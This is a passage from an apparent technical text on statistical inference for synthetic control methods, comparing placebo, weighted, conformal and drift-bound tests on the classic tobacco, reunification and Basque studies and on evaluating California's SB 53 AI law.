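Another defence does not assume a lottery and takes the treated jurisdiction as given. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that relabelling the units would not change the joint distribution of their no-rule ratios, even given that this particular jurisdiction legislated. If this holds, the treated unit is equally likely to hold any rank under the null, and the placebo p-value is valid however the government reached its decision. The first row of the table above shows this case, with the hub ranking first one time in eight.

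Exchangeability is an especially strong assumption for synthetic controls. *Synthetic Control and Inference* (Hahn and Shi, 2017) examines an ideal case in which the researcher knows the correct weights and the synthetic control removes every common trend. A unit's gap is then its own noise minus a weighted average of its donors' noise. One unit may draw on a single donor and another on ten, so their gaps combine noise in different proportions. Dividing each gap by its standard deviation equalises the spread, but if the noise has a finite variance, the gaps' distributions have the same shape only if the noise is normal.

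They also ran 1,000 simulations of each of four designs, which varied whether the weight fell on two donors or many, and whether part of a common trend remained in the gap after weighting. They used the gap itself as the statistic. The error rate was most distorted in the two designs with a leftover trend, and neither very long pre-periods nor the true weights removed the distortion. A referee objected that no synthetic control could track the treated unit in those two designs, and that a careful researcher would therefore not have used the method.

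Hahn and Shi report a different reply from Abadie, that placebo tests often rest on randomisation, which provides the required symmetry. That is a good answer when treatment was randomised, but it doesn't help an evaluator who assumed exchangeability because there was no randomisation.

Ferman and Pinto studied the prediction-error ratio, which performs much better than the raw gap. In their examples with 20 units and the correct weights, a 5% test rejected a true null 4.0% to 5.5% of the time, even when one unit's noise was far larger or smaller than the others'. The serious errors appeared when they estimated the weights from data, as researchers must in any real study.

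In those simulations, the 20 units formed ten pairs, each with its own trend, and there were ten periods after the policy. The same unit was always treated, and the policy had no effect. The table gives the rejection rates of a nominal 5% test.

| Design | 5 pre-periods | 20 pre-periods | 100 pre-periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated unit has a tenth of the donors' noise variance | 13.7% | 8.9% | 6.2% |
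| The same, with persistent trends | 24.0% | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Treated unit's trend rises by 1 standard deviation after the start date | 6.8% | 12.6% | 17.4% |
| It rises by 2 standard deviations | 12.8% | 32.1% | 41.6% |
| It rises by 2, and units also share slow-moving trends | 8.0% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

The first two rows concern unequal variances. The weights minimise the error before the start date, so with a short series that error understates how badly the synthetic control will miss later. In these simulations, this inflated the ratio of the low-variance treated unit more than those of its high-variance donors, so the ratios were not comparable. More data helped, though persistent trends slowed the improvement. Ferman and Pinto's adjusted statistic, which allows for persistence, still rejected 15.8% of the time with 20 pre-periods.

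An early AI regulator may well have less noisy outcomes than its donors, because outcomes in a large economy average over many companies, while a small donor's patent count or job listings can jump when one firm moves. The series are also short. The 12 quarters before SB 53 took effect fall between the table's first two columns.

The remaining rows show selection on trends, which occurs when a jurisdiction adopts a policy just as its outcome is about to move anyway. The synthetic control could remove this movement by putting all the weight on the treated unit's partner, which shares its trend. But the estimated weights also go to other donors, so part of the rise stays in the gap. More data made the problem worse here, probably because a longer series reduces the noise in the ratio without removing the bias. Slow-moving trends reduced the distortion by making every gap noisier.

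A government might pass an AI law because its AI sector is starting to boom. Hiring would have risen without the law, but the evaluator would attribute the rise in the gap to the law. A government might also legislate after a run of incidents that was going to subside anyway. An evaluator using the placebo test would take both changes as evidence that the law had an effect.

Selection does not always bias the estimate. In *Identification and Inference for Synthetic Controls with Confounding*, Imbens and Viviano (2023) model which states adopt a rule as depending on the states' own characteristics, and when they adopt it as depending on the wider economy. A synthetic control can handle any selection on timing if its weights match the treated unit on the characteristics that influenced who legislated, which is feasible when there are only a few. In their minimum-wage example, the decision may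 depend on a few broad sectors of the economy rather than on each sector separately.

For AI laws, the size of the characteristics may be a bigger problem than their number. If the decision to legislate depended mainly on how many AI developers a state hosts, no mixture of donor states can match California on that count. Imbens and Viviano also assume that the processes that determine which state acts and when it acts are independent. This assumption fails if a state acts because its own AI sector is surging.

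### The ranking as a description

The originators of the placebo test often describe it more modestly. In their 2015 article on German reunification, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller define the p-value as the probability of an estimate at least as large as the actual one "when the intervention is reassigned at random in the data set". On this reading, the researcher reassigns the intervention only as a thought experiment and makes no claim about how the policy came about, so the statement "1 of 39" is true by construction. Ferman and Pinto quote this definition and agree that it is a useful measure, but they still ask how the test performs without random assignment.

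Firpo and Possebom, in *Synthetic Control Method*, quote the same article's rationale that confidence in an estimate would be "severely undermined" if the method produced effects of similar size where no intervention took place. This is a sound reason to look at the placebo gaps, but it applies mainly when the results are bad. If six of seven donors have larger ratios than the treated unit, the method often errs by that much, and the evaluator has little reason to attribute the gap to the rule. If the treated unit ranks first, the evaluator has ruled out that objection but not the possibility that this jurisdiction would have diverged anyway.

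Ferguson and Ross make the descriptive reading more precise by bounding the error in the weights. They avoid probability because it is often unclear which random process could describe a few dissimilar units, perhaps chosen non-randomly. In the simplest version of their method, the range of plausible effects is a rescaled placebo error, so comparing the treated unit's gap with the donors' gaps makes sense even without random assignment. The evaluator must instead defend the assumption that the weights are no more wrong for the treated unit than for a chosen donor. That assumption is doubtful for a hub that has outgrown every donor.

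Treating the placebo test as descriptive is the safest of the three defences, but it supports the weakest conclusions. A rank of 1 among 39 describes only those 39 states and does not justify a 5% threshold or the word "significant". A paper that defends its placebo test as descriptive but reports significance at the 5% level is still assuming uniform assignment or exchangeability.

### Weighting the p-value

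If the evaluator knew each unit's chance of adopting the rule, the guarantee could be restored. The weighted p-value gives each unit its own probability instead of $1/N$:

$$p(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\, \mathbf{1}\{R_i \ge R_I\}.$$

Suppose we add up the units' probabilities of being the adopter, starting with the largest ratio and going down the ranking. The test rejects only for units reached before the running total exceeds $\alpha$. The probability that the adopter is one of those units is at most $\alpha$, so the Type I error is at most $\alpha$.

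Because the sum always includes the treated unit, the p-value cannot fall below $\pi_I$. If the hub adopts the rule and ranks first, its p-value is 0.5 instead of 0.125, however large the effect. If a jurisdiction with a 2% chance of adopting the rule does so and ranks first, the p-value is 0.02, even with only eight units. Ranking first is therefore much better evidence of an effect when the law was unlikely, provided that it really was unlikely and the evaluator didn't choose the 2% after seeing the ranking.

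The probabilities are rarely known, so Firpo and Possebom ask how unequal they would have to be to change the test's conclusion. They set

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\phi v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi v_j}},$$

where each $v_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\phi$ measures the departure from equal chances. At $\phi = 0$ all units are equally likely. A unit with $v_i = 1$ is $e^{\phi}$ times as likely to adopt the rule as one with $v_i = 0$. The worst case for a significant result sets $v_i = 1$ for the treated unit and everything ranked above it, and 0 for the rest. If the treated unit ranks $k$th, the p-value reaches $\alpha$ when

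$$e^{\phi} = \frac{\alpha\,(N-k)}{k\,(1-\alpha)} .$$

The Basque Country ranked second among the 14 regions that Firpo and Possebom kept. They report that its p-value rises to 3/14 at $\phi = 0.495$, which means the two top-ranked regions would need to be only 64% more likely to be treated than the others. The corresponding $\phi$ averaged 0.995 in comparable simulations in which the test rejected, so they call the Basque result not very robust.

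This breakdown value depends only on the rank, the number of units and the level, so it adds no information about the size of the effect beyond the rank. But it restates the p-value as a ratio of adoption probabilities, which an evaluator can compare with the politics. For California's first place among 39 states, $e^\phi$ is exactly 2 at the 5% level. If California was more than twice as likely as each other state to adopt a tobacco programme like Proposition 99, the result is no longer significant. No result with 39 units could be more robust, because first place is the best possible rank.

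The analysis can also lower a p-value. West Germany's placebo p-value of 1/17 falls to 0.05 if each of the other countries was about 19% more likely than West Germany to be the treated one. Whether the result is significant at the 5% level therefore depends on a small difference in a probability that is hard even to define for reunification.

If the treated jurisdiction ranks first and was $r$ times as likely to legislate as each donor, the result stays significant at the 5% level only with at least $19r$ donors. For $r = 5$, that is 95 donors.

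### Gamma and the leave-two-out test

Lei and Sudijono extend the idea to the leave-two-out test. Each pair of opponents counts in proportion to the product of their probabilities:

$$p_{\text{w}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \pi_i \pi_j\, \mathbf{1}\{I \text{ does not win against } i, j\}}{\sum_{i<j} \pi_i \pi_j},$$

where both sums run over pairs of donors. They then limit the probabilities with a single number, Gamma:

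$$\frac{1}{\Gamma N} \le \pi_i \le \frac{\Gamma}{N} .$$

At $\Gamma = 1$, every unit has the same probability, $1/N$. At $\Gamma = 2$, each unit's probability lies between $1/(2N)$ and $2/N$, so one unit's probability can be up to four times another's.

The procedure starts from a significant result. For a given Gamma, the evaluator finds the probabilities within the limits that make the weighted p-value as large as possible. The breakdown value is the smallest Gamma at which this maximum exceeds $\alpha$. This optimisation is difficult in general, but Lei and Sudijono expect standard solvers to handle the small numbers of units in these studies.

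They report breakdown values at the 5% level of about 1.4 for Proposition 99 and 1.1 for German reunification. The Basque result has no breakdown value because it was not significant to begin with. The last column applies the same method to jurisdiction A, which won all but one of its 21 matches.

| | Proposition 99 | German reunification | Jurisdiction A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-two-out p-value | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
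| Breakdown value of Gamma | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| Equal probability, $1/N$ | 2.6% | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| Range allowed at breakdown | 1.8–3.6% | 5.3–6.5% | 12.2–12.8% |

Lei and Sudijono describe the California result as robust to moderate confounding. At the breakdown value, the state most likely to be treated is about twice as likely to be treated as the least likely one, which is a small difference in readiness to tax tobacco among American states. The German result holds only if the chances of treatment are almost equal, and A's holds only if they are even closer to equal.

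An evaluator can estimate the breakdown value without a solver. Raising two opponents' probabilities by a factor of Gamma raises the weight of their match by about Gamma squared, so the breakdown value is roughly $\sqrt{\alpha / p_{\text{LTO}}}$. This gives 1.44, 1.10 and 1.02 for the three cases. The estimate is only a guide, because the probabilities must sum to one and the limits may not allow every lost match to gain weight at once.

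The breakdown value can miss a high error rate because the weighted p-value weights the matches by the opponents' probabilities and gives no direct weight to the treated unit's own. Suppose the hub wins all 21 of its matches. Its weighted p-value is zero for every set of probabilities, so no value of Gamma overturns the result. But if the hub would also have won them all without a rule, the Type I error is 50%. A large breakdown value is therefore weak evidence unless the evaluator also reports a bound on the error rate.

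Lei and Sudijono provide one. Write $g = \Gamma/N$. If $\alpha$ is at most 1/3 and $\Gamma$ at most $N/4$, the probability that the weighted p-value, computed at the true probabilities, is $\alpha$ or less under the null is at most

$$\frac{3(1-g) - \sqrt{9(1-g)^2 - 12\left[g - \tfrac{4}{3}g^2 + \alpha\left(1 - 2g - \tfrac{1}{N} + 2g^2\right)\right]}}{2} .$$

At a nominal 5% and a Gamma of 1.5, this formula gives 23.0% for eight units and 17.0% for 12. Some of that excess is not due to unequal chances. Even at $\Gamma = 1$, where chances are equal, the formula gives 16.7% and 12.8%, above the earlier ceilings of 12.5% and 8.3%. Those ceilings are lower because they are rounded down to a multiple of $1/N$, which is valid only when chances are equal.

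A simpler argument gives a tighter bound for small pools. Counting matches limits how many units can win nearly all of theirs, whatever each unit's probability of being treated. That probability is at most $\Gamma/N$ for each of those units, so the error rate of the unweighted leave-two-out test is at most $\Gamma$ times its earlier ceiling. The same bound applies if an evaluator rejects only when the largest weighted p-value is at most 5%, because the search for that p-value includes the case of equal probabilities.

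| Units | Gamma × ceiling, Gamma 1.5 | Lei and Sudijono's bound, Gamma 1.5 | Gamma × ceiling, Gamma 2 | Lei and Sudijono's bound, Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18.8% | 23.0% | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 12.5% | 17.0% | 16.7% | 21.2% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 12.2% | 10.0% | 14.7% |
| 39 | 7.7% | 8.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% |

These are worst cases. The actual error rate may be much lower if no donor would dominate the tournament, or if the jurisdictions likely to legislate are not the ones that would dominate it. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and with eight jurisdictions even a Gamma of 1.5 allows an error rate nearly four times the nominal level.

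### What Gamma is credible for AI laws

The formula for $\pi_i$ turns beliefs about politics into a value of Gamma. For SB 53 and the earlier pool of 17 donor states, $N$ is 18. By late 2026, two of the other 49 states, New York and Illinois, had enacted similar laws. This suggests a chance of about 4% for an average state, and the table assumes that each donor had that chance.

| California's chance of legislating | Probability that California is the sole adopter among the 18 | Gamma needed |
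|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 13% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 26% | 4.6 |
| 50% | 58% | 10.4 |

A Gamma of 5 or 10 is easier to believe than 1.5, which would require California to have been only slightly more likely than an average state to pass a frontier AI law. California's legislature had already passed the broader SB 1047 in 2024, and several of the largest developers are based in the state. The 4% figure is crude, because large states may have been more likely to act than small ones and California may have influenced New York and Illinois. But even if each donor state had a 10% chance of passing a law and California had a 50% chance, Gamma would have to be 6.2.

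With such values, no result from this pool could be significant at the 5% level. If California ranked first, the placebo test's weighted p-value would be the value in the middle column of the table, which is 0.26 if California's chance was 20%. With a ratio of odds near six, the $19r$ rule requires more than 110 donors, but there are only 50 states.

An evaluator might try to estimate the probabilities of adoption instead of bounding them. Lei and Sudijono give the example of earthquakes, where seismologists can estimate the rate in each region from past data. The United States has only three adoptions of frontier AI laws, far too few to fit a model with several predictors. An evaluator could use data on a larger group of laws, such as those on data privacy or consumer AI, to predict adoption from party control, the size of the technology sector and earlier bills. This would replace an assumption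 of equal chances with a documented estimate, but it would also assume that legislatures choose frontier AI laws for the same reasons as the others.

The estimates would still be uncertain, so they work better as the centre of a sensitivity analysis than as exact weights. Lei and Sudijono note that their procedure works with any limits set by a single number, so an evaluator could let each probability range from its estimate divided by Gamma to its estimate multiplied by Gamma. A Gamma of 1.5 is much easier to defend around a reasoned estimate than around $1/N$.

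However, a good forecast of who legislates may not be enough. The proof treats the no-rule outcomes as fixed, so $\pi_i$ has to be the probability of adoption given those outcomes, including those after the start date. If legislators acted because they foresaw a boom that past data do not reveal, a model based on party control and earlier bills gives the wrong probability. This is selection on trends again, and data on past legislation cannot rule it out.

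The evaluator can still report the result with the political assumption it depends on. If California ranked first of 18 in a test at the 10% level, for example, the report could read: "California had the largest prediction-error ratio of 18 states (p = 0.056 if every state was equally likely to pass the law). The result is significant at 10% only if California's odds of passing it were no more than 1.9 times those of any other state."

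## Inference from the time series when the start date was not random

If politics made the treated jurisdiction far more likely to legislate than its donors, an evaluator can instead compare it with itself at other times. The evaluator tests whether the gap between the jurisdiction and its synthetic control is larger after the start date than in periods without the rule. This test does not depend on other governments' chances of legislating, but the evaluator needs a reason to think that, without the rule, the period after the start date would have resembled the periods before it.

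### A false start date

The simplest version is the in-time placebo. The evaluator pretends that the rule began at an earlier date, fits the weights only on data from before that date, and examines the gap between the actual and synthetic outcomes from the false date to the real one. Unless people anticipated the rule, it can't have caused this gap, so the gap shows the synthetic control's error on data that were not used to fit its weights.

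Spruk's reanalyses of the three classic studies contain figures of this kind. He fitted the weights on roughly the first half of each pre-policy period and applied them to the second half, allowing for a constant difference in level. The table gives the root mean squared gap in each half.

| Study | False date | Gap before the false date | Gap after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 99 | 1980 | 0.34 packs | 2.5 packs |
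| German reunification | 1976 | $17 | $857 |
| Basque terrorism | 1962 | $25 | $94 |

The gap between West Germany and its synthetic control grew fiftyfold at a false treatment date. When Spruk fitted the weights on all the years before reunification, he estimated an effect of −$1,728 per person. The error at the false date was about half as large.

A large gap at a false date is a good reason to distrust the later estimate, but a small gap is weaker reassurance because it can't rule out later shocks. The check also leaves less data for fitting the weights. Developers may have begun to respond to SB 53 in autumn 2024, so the false date has to fall well before then. With quarterly data from the start of 2023, a false date of January 2024 leaves four quarters for fitting the weights and three for measuring the error.

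### If chance had picked the date

A single false date gives one comparison and no p-value. To get a p-value, suppose that chance picked the start date $D$ uniformly from $M$ candidate dates. For each candidate $d$, the evaluator fits the weights on earlier data and computes a statistic $S_d$, such as the mean squared gap over the following year. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{d=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{S_d \ge S_D\}.$$

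The proof that the Type I error rate is at most $\alpha$ is the same as for the placebo test, with dates in place of jurisdictions.

With $M$ candidate dates, the smallest possible p-value is $1/M$, so a 5% test needs at least 20 dates. If each fit for SB 53 needs at least eight quarters, data starting in 2023 allow five candidates, from January 2025 to January 2026, and the p-value cannot fall below 0.2. Monthly data with at least 24 months for each fit allow 13 candidates and a smallest possible p-value of 0.077. Twenty quarterly candidates would require data from spring 2019, when the market for AI was very different.

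The window also has to be one the evaluator could have fixed without knowing the actual date. If it ends at the actual date to exclude periods affected by the rule, the actual date is always the last candidate. Suppose the synthetic control's errors grow every year because the AI market is accelerating. The last date then always has the largest statistic, and with 20 candidates a nominal 5% test rejects a true null every time. Extending the window past the actual date avoids this problem, but the evaluator has to wait longer for data, and a real effect will distort the fits for the later candidates.

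Even when the window is long enough, a law's start date is rarely random. The duties under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all begin on a 1 January. If January is the only realistic starting month, 20 candidate dates require 20 years of data. An evaluator who instead treats every month as equally likely will mistake ordinary new-year changes in budgets and hiring for effects of the law.

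The more serious problem is that legislators respond to events that also affect the outcome. Suppose the window covers 20 quarters, a new AI product appears in the tenth, and the jurisdiction's AI hiring diverges from the donors' over the following year. The statistic is then largest for a start date just after the launch. If there was a 40% chance that the government would act in that quarter, the Type I error rate is 40% instead of 5%. A slow legislature might act only after hiring had levelled off, and the test could then reject too rarely. The error rate depends on how the usual delay in lawmaking compares with the time the shock takes to have its full effect on hiring, and the evaluator seldom knows either. A surprise date, such as that of Italy's ChatGPT ban, prevents anticipation, but a government can surprise companies and still be reacting to a shock.

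### Permuting the residuals

Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, developed a test that requires neither a random jurisdiction nor a random date. It takes both as given, and its probabilities come from noise in the treated unit's outcome. The outcome without the rule is

$$Y_{1t}(0) = P_t + u_t ,$$

where $P_t$ is what the correct synthetic control would predict and $u_t$ is a temporary shock with mean zero. In place of random assignment, the researchers assume that the shocks are stationary, which means that they follow the same distribution throughout, and that the rule does not alter them. With $T_0$ periods before the start date, $T_*$ after it and $T$ in total, the test has four steps.

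1. Choose a hypothesis about the effect in each period after the start date, such as zero throughout, and subtract that effect from the treated unit's outcomes. If the hypothesis is true, the series now shows the outcome without the rule in all $T$ periods.
2. Fit the synthetic control on all $T$ periods, including those after the start date, and record the residuals $\hat u_t$.
3. Compute the statistic $S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T_*}}\sum_{t>T_0}|\hat u_t|$.
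4. Rearrange the residuals in time and recompute $S$ for each arrangement. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the actual one, in which $S$ is at least as large as its actual value.

The second step departs from the usual practice of fitting weights only on data from before the start date. That practice makes the earlier residuals artificially small, so the later ones would look large even if the rule did nothing. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated the test with 50 donors and one period after the start date. With 19 earlier periods, fitting on all periods kept the error rate closer to its nominal 10% than fitting on earlier data alone did with 99.

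To get a confidence interval for one period, the evaluator drops the other periods after the start date and inverts the test, as with the placebo test.

If the residuals are exchangeable over time, the test is exactly valid even when the model for $P_t$ is wrong. Data that are independent and identically distributed across periods would satisfy this condition, but economic series rarely are. Otherwise the guarantee is approximate and requires shocks with only short-lived dependence and an accurate estimate of $P_t$. Chernozhukov and colleagues bound the difference between the actual and nominal error rates by a constant times a sum of terms, one of which is

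$$\left(\frac{T_*}{T_0}\right)^{1/4}\log T .$$

With 12 quarters before SB 53 and four after, this term is 2.1. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so unless the unknown constant is small, the bound gives no information for a series this short, and the case for the test rests on simulations.

The evaluator may use every ordering if the shocks are independent, but only cyclic shifts if a high quarter tends to follow another high quarter. A cyclic shift slides the whole series along and wraps the end round to the beginning. There are only $T$ of these shifts, so the p-value is again limited to multiples of $1/T$.

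| Data | Smallest p-value, cyclic shifts | Smallest p-value, all orderings | Smallest p-value, average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 quarters before, 1 after | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 12 quarters before, 4 after | 0.063 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| 36 months before, 12 after | 0.021 | Below 0.0001 | 0.25 |

The last column is for hypotheses about the average effect, without specifying the effect in each period. To test these, the researchers first average the data into blocks as long as the period after the start date, so the effective sample size is $T/T_*$. A 5% test of the average effect over one year needs 20 years of data, however often the statistical office publishes.

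Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend always running a placebo specification test first. This in-time placebo applies the same procedure to the data from before the rule, treating the last few of those periods as if the rule had already begun. It gives a p-value, and a rejection is evidence against the model. *Tree-based Synthetic Control Methods* (2019), a study of the decision to move the US embassy in Israel, ran this test and found some serial dependence in its residuals, which is a reason to prefer cyclic shifts. For SB 53, though, 12 quarters allow only 12 shifts, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.083 and the test cannot reject the model at the 5% level, however badly it fits.

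### Prediction intervals and the cross-fitted t-test

Cattaneo, Feng and Titiunik (2019), in *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods*, also treat the jurisdiction and date as given. They split the error of the estimated effect into two parts:

$$\hat\tau_t - \tau_t = \sum_{j=2}^{N}(w_j^0 - \hat w_j)\,Y_{jt} + e_t .$$

The first part of the error arises because the evaluator estimates the weights $\hat w_j$ from limited data, so they differ from the best attainable weights $w_j^0$. The second part, $e_t$, is the error that would remain in period $t$ even with the best weights. The researchers find a range that contains the first part with probability at least $1-\alpha_1$ and another that contains the second with probability at least $1-\alpha_2$. Adding the ranges gives an interval with coverage of at least $1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2$. They call it a prediction interval because they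 treat the effect in a given period as random.

For the first range, Cattaneo and colleagues simulate noise of the size seen before the rule and calculate how far it could move the weights. The second range is harder to estimate because nobody observes $e_t$ after the rule begins. They offer three ways to estimate the spread of $e_t$ from earlier residuals, and all three replace random assignment with the assumption that later errors resemble earlier ones. They call such assumptions strong but difficult to avoid, and recommend asking how large $e_t$ would have to be before the interval included zero.

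The method has no fixed minimum number of periods, but its formal guarantee needs a long series. In the simplest case, the upper bound on the probability that the guarantee for the weights fails includes a term of at least $4d^4/T_0$, where $d$ is the number of donors plus one. With 17 donors and $T_0 = 12$ quarters, this term is about 35,000, which is far above 1, so the bound is uninformative.

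The cross-fitted t-test comes from a 2026 paper by Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, and Spruk describes how it works. The evaluator divides the periods before the rule into $K$ blocks, usually three. For each block, the evaluator fits the weights on the other earlier periods, computes the average gap after the start date, and subtracts the average gap in the omitted block. This removes a constant error from the estimate. The final estimate is the average of the $K$ results, and its standard error is

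$$\sqrt{1+\frac{Kr}{T_*}}\;\frac{s}{\sqrt K},$$

where $r$ is the block length and $s$ the standard deviation of the $K$ results. With three blocks of four quarters and four quarters after the start date, the 95% interval extends about $5s$ on either side, because a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom has a critical value of 4.30.

Stationarity with weak dependence again replaces random assignment as the assumption, and the theory needs many periods both before and after the rule. *Orthogonalized Synthetic Controls* points out that the t-test also requires conditions that make the estimator unbiased in large samples. Its own method avoids these conditions and gave a significant result for Swedish carbon pricing where several other methods did not. But it also needs long series on both sides of the start date, so it can't be used for an AI law with a year of data.

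### Measuring drift on later data

None of these methods handles a treated unit that was already drifting away from its donors. Spruk's method is designed for that case. He divides the periods before the rule into a training block and a later validation block, and estimates the weights from the training block alone. The gap in the validation block then shows how the treated unit drifts from a synthetic control fitted without those data.

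Next, the evaluator extrapolates the drift. The basic version fits a straight line to the validation gaps and extends it past the start date. The estimated effect $\hat\theta$ is the average gap after the start date minus the average of the extended line. If the line would have continued without the rule, this estimate is unbiased, however steep the drift.

A line may bend, however. Spruk writes the gap that would have occurred without the rule, apart from noise, as

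$$c + d\,x_t + q(x_t), \qquad |q''(x)| \le C,$$

where $x_t$ is time. The level $c$ and slope $d$ can take any value. The bound $C$ limits the curvature, which is how fast the slope can change. The interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm \big(C\kappa + t_{n-2}\,\hat\sigma\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of validation periods, $t_{n-2}$ the critical value of the t-distribution, $\hat\sigma$ the standard error of the extrapolation, and $\kappa$ the largest error that one unit of curvature can cause. The breakdown curvature is the smallest $C$ at which the interval includes zero:

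$$C^* = \frac{\max(0,\ |\hat\theta| - t_{n-2}\,\hat\sigma)}{\kappa}.$$

The evaluator reports $C^*$ and compares it with how sharply the donors' own gaps bend. If most donors' gaps bend more sharply than $C^*$, the conclusion requires the treated unit to have been unusually steady.

This limit on bending replaces random assignment. Spruk also assumes that the noise is normal, independent across periods, and equally large in the validation block and after the rule. The government's decision may depend on the jurisdiction's underlying path but not on its future noise. Under these assumptions, the interval is valid in samples of any size.

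The method can in principle be used with three validation periods, but the critical value is then 12.7, compared with 2.78 for six. For SB 53, the 12 quarters before the law could be split into two blocks of six, followed by four quarters under the law. The standard error is then 1.36 times the standard deviation of the noise, and $\kappa$ is 11.7. If the noise has a standard deviation of one advertised AI job per 100,000 workers, the interval extends 3.8 jobs either side of the estimate before any allowance for curvature. An estimate of −8 has a breakdown curvature of $(8-3.8)/11.7$, or 0.36. The interval therefore includes zero if the slope of the gap could have changed by 0.36 jobs per quarter, every quarter.

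### Coverage in simulations

Spruk tested these methods on simulated panels with 14 donors, 11 periods before the policy and ten after it, with one period left out in between. The treated unit's level was always below every donor's, so no mixture of them could match it. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true effect.

| Method | Grows like the donors | Grows more slowly than any donor | Persistent noise | Temporary shock before the policy | Bends like the donors | Bends more than any donor |
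|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional interval, drift bound known | 82% | 99% | 61% | 9% | – | – |
| Conformal, cyclic shifts | 94% | 41% | 97% | 96% | – | – |
| Prediction interval | 99% | 100% | 85% | 40% | 78% | 68% |
| Cross-fitted t-test, level differences removed | 89% | 36% | 81% | 55% | 67% | 73% |
| Spruk, straight-line drift | 95% | 95% | 77% | 99% | 77% | 23% |
| Spruk, curvature bound from the donors | – | – | – | – | 99% | 80% |

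The conventional interval fits the weights and estimates the noise on the same periods. It covered the true effect only 82% of the time in the easiest setting, even though Spruk supplied the correct bound on the drift. The weights had partly fitted the noise, so the residuals understated it. Fitting the weights on the training block and measuring the noise on the validation block raised coverage to 92%. The conventional interval reached 99% in the next column because the residuals there contained the drift itself, which exaggerated the noise and widened the interval.

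Prediction intervals were the strongest competitor. In the first setting they were slightly shorter than Spruk's and excluded zero in 99% of simulations, compared with 95% for his. The conformal intervals covered well there but were so wide that they detected the effect only 31% of the time. The t-test did badly when the treated unit drifted, because drift pushes the estimates from all the blocks in the same direction, so their spread doesn't reveal the drift. Spruk notes that the t-test was designed for longer and more stable series.

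His own method's coverage fell below the intended 95% when its assumptions were violated. Persistent noise cut coverage to 77%. For moderate persistence, he calculates larger critical values, such as 4.16 instead of 2.78 in one design. Coverage fell to 23% when the method assumed a straight line but the treated unit's path bent more than any donor's. Taking the curvature bound from the donors raised this only to 80%, because their paths bent less than the treated unit's. When the treated unit bent like the donors, the same bound gave 99% coverage, but the intervals were more than twice as long and power fell from 89% to 45%.

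### The three classic studies again

Spruk's reanalyses use only the outcomes, not the original studies' other predictors. The curvature figures are changes in the slope of the gap per year, and the Basque amounts are in 1986 dollars.

| | Proposition 99 | German reunification | Basque terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted on | 1970–1979 | 1960–1975 | 1955–1961 |
| Drift measured on | 1980–1988 | 1976–1990 | 1962–1969 |
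| Effect if the drift was straight | −8.1 packs | −$2,112 | −$860 |
| 95% interval | −15.1 to −1.0 | −$2,398 to −$1,826 | −$1,080 to −$630 |
| Breakdown curvature, straight-line baseline | 0.017 packs | $19.1 | $3.3 |
| Donors that bend more | 34 of 38 | 4 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Breakdown curvature, best baseline | 0.017 packs | $72.5 | $3.3 |
| Donors that bend more | 34 of 38 | 0 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

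The "best baseline" can give extra weight to the last validation years, which reduces the error from bending but adds noise. This weighting made no difference in California or the Basque Country.

California's result is the most fragile of the three. A curvature of 0.017 is enough to bring zero into the interval, though it changes the slope by only 0.2 packs a year over the 12 years after the tax. When Spruk extended the training block to two-thirds of the earlier years, the interval included zero even with no curvature. Allowing the noise in successive years to have a correlation as high as 0.2 also brings zero into the interval, whereas the other two intervals still excluded zero with correlations of up to 0.9.

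West Germany's result looks strongest, but it depends heavily on 1990. The best baseline gives that year a weight of 2.47, and the monetary union of July 1990 may already have affected output. Without 1990, the breakdown curvature falls from $72.5 to $33.8, and one donor exceeds that value. The result also depends on how the evaluator handles drift. If the evaluator subtracts the average validation gap instead of extending the line, reunification appears to have raised income by $629 per person, with an interval of $511 to $747. The gap had been rising for years, and this method attributes the whole rise to reunification.

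The three studies rank differently here than in the placebo tests. California had the smallest placebo p-value but has the weakest result by this method. The Basque Country ranked only seventh of 17 in its placebo test, but its result holds even if its drift is allowed to bend more than most of its donors' drifts do. Unlike a placebo test, Spruk's method tests whether the treated unit departed from its own earlier drift, and California's later gap was largely a continuation of a drift that began before the tax. An evaluator who runs both methods on an AI law should expect them to disagree sometimes and should report both results.

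The conformal sets in the same reanalysis are of little use. California's runs from −99 to 91 packs. West Germany's is empty because the test rejected every constant effect Spruk tried. This is evidence against the assumption of stationary residuals.

### Taking the drift bound from the donors

An evaluator may prefer to limit the slope of the drift instead of its curvature, and can use the donors to set that limit. Spruk's procedure splits each donor's data into the same training and validation blocks and estimates the donor's "effect", which should be zero. The limit on the treated unit's drift is the largest of these errors plus an allowance for the treated unit's own noise.

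The limit fails if the treated unit's error exceeds every donor's. With $J$ donors and exchangeable errors, the probability of that is at most $1/(J+1)$, so the guaranteed coverage is

$$1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{J+1}.$$

Since $J+1$ is $N$, the number of jurisdictions in the test, this is the same $1/N$ as in the placebo test. With 14 donors, it lowers the guaranteed coverage of a nominal 95% interval by 6.7 percentage points, to 88.3%. The guarantee would be 89.4% with the 17 donors for SB 53 and 82.5% with seven. With 19 donors the reduction is exactly five points, which leaves no allowance for noise, so a 95% guarantee requires at least 20 donors.

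This version also requires exchangeability across jurisdictions, which the time-series methods were meant to avoid. Spruk's straight-line and curvature intervals avoid both that assumption and the minimum p-value of $1/(J+1)$ if the evaluator sets the curvature bound without using the donors' later outcomes.

### A global AI shock that hits one jurisdiction harder

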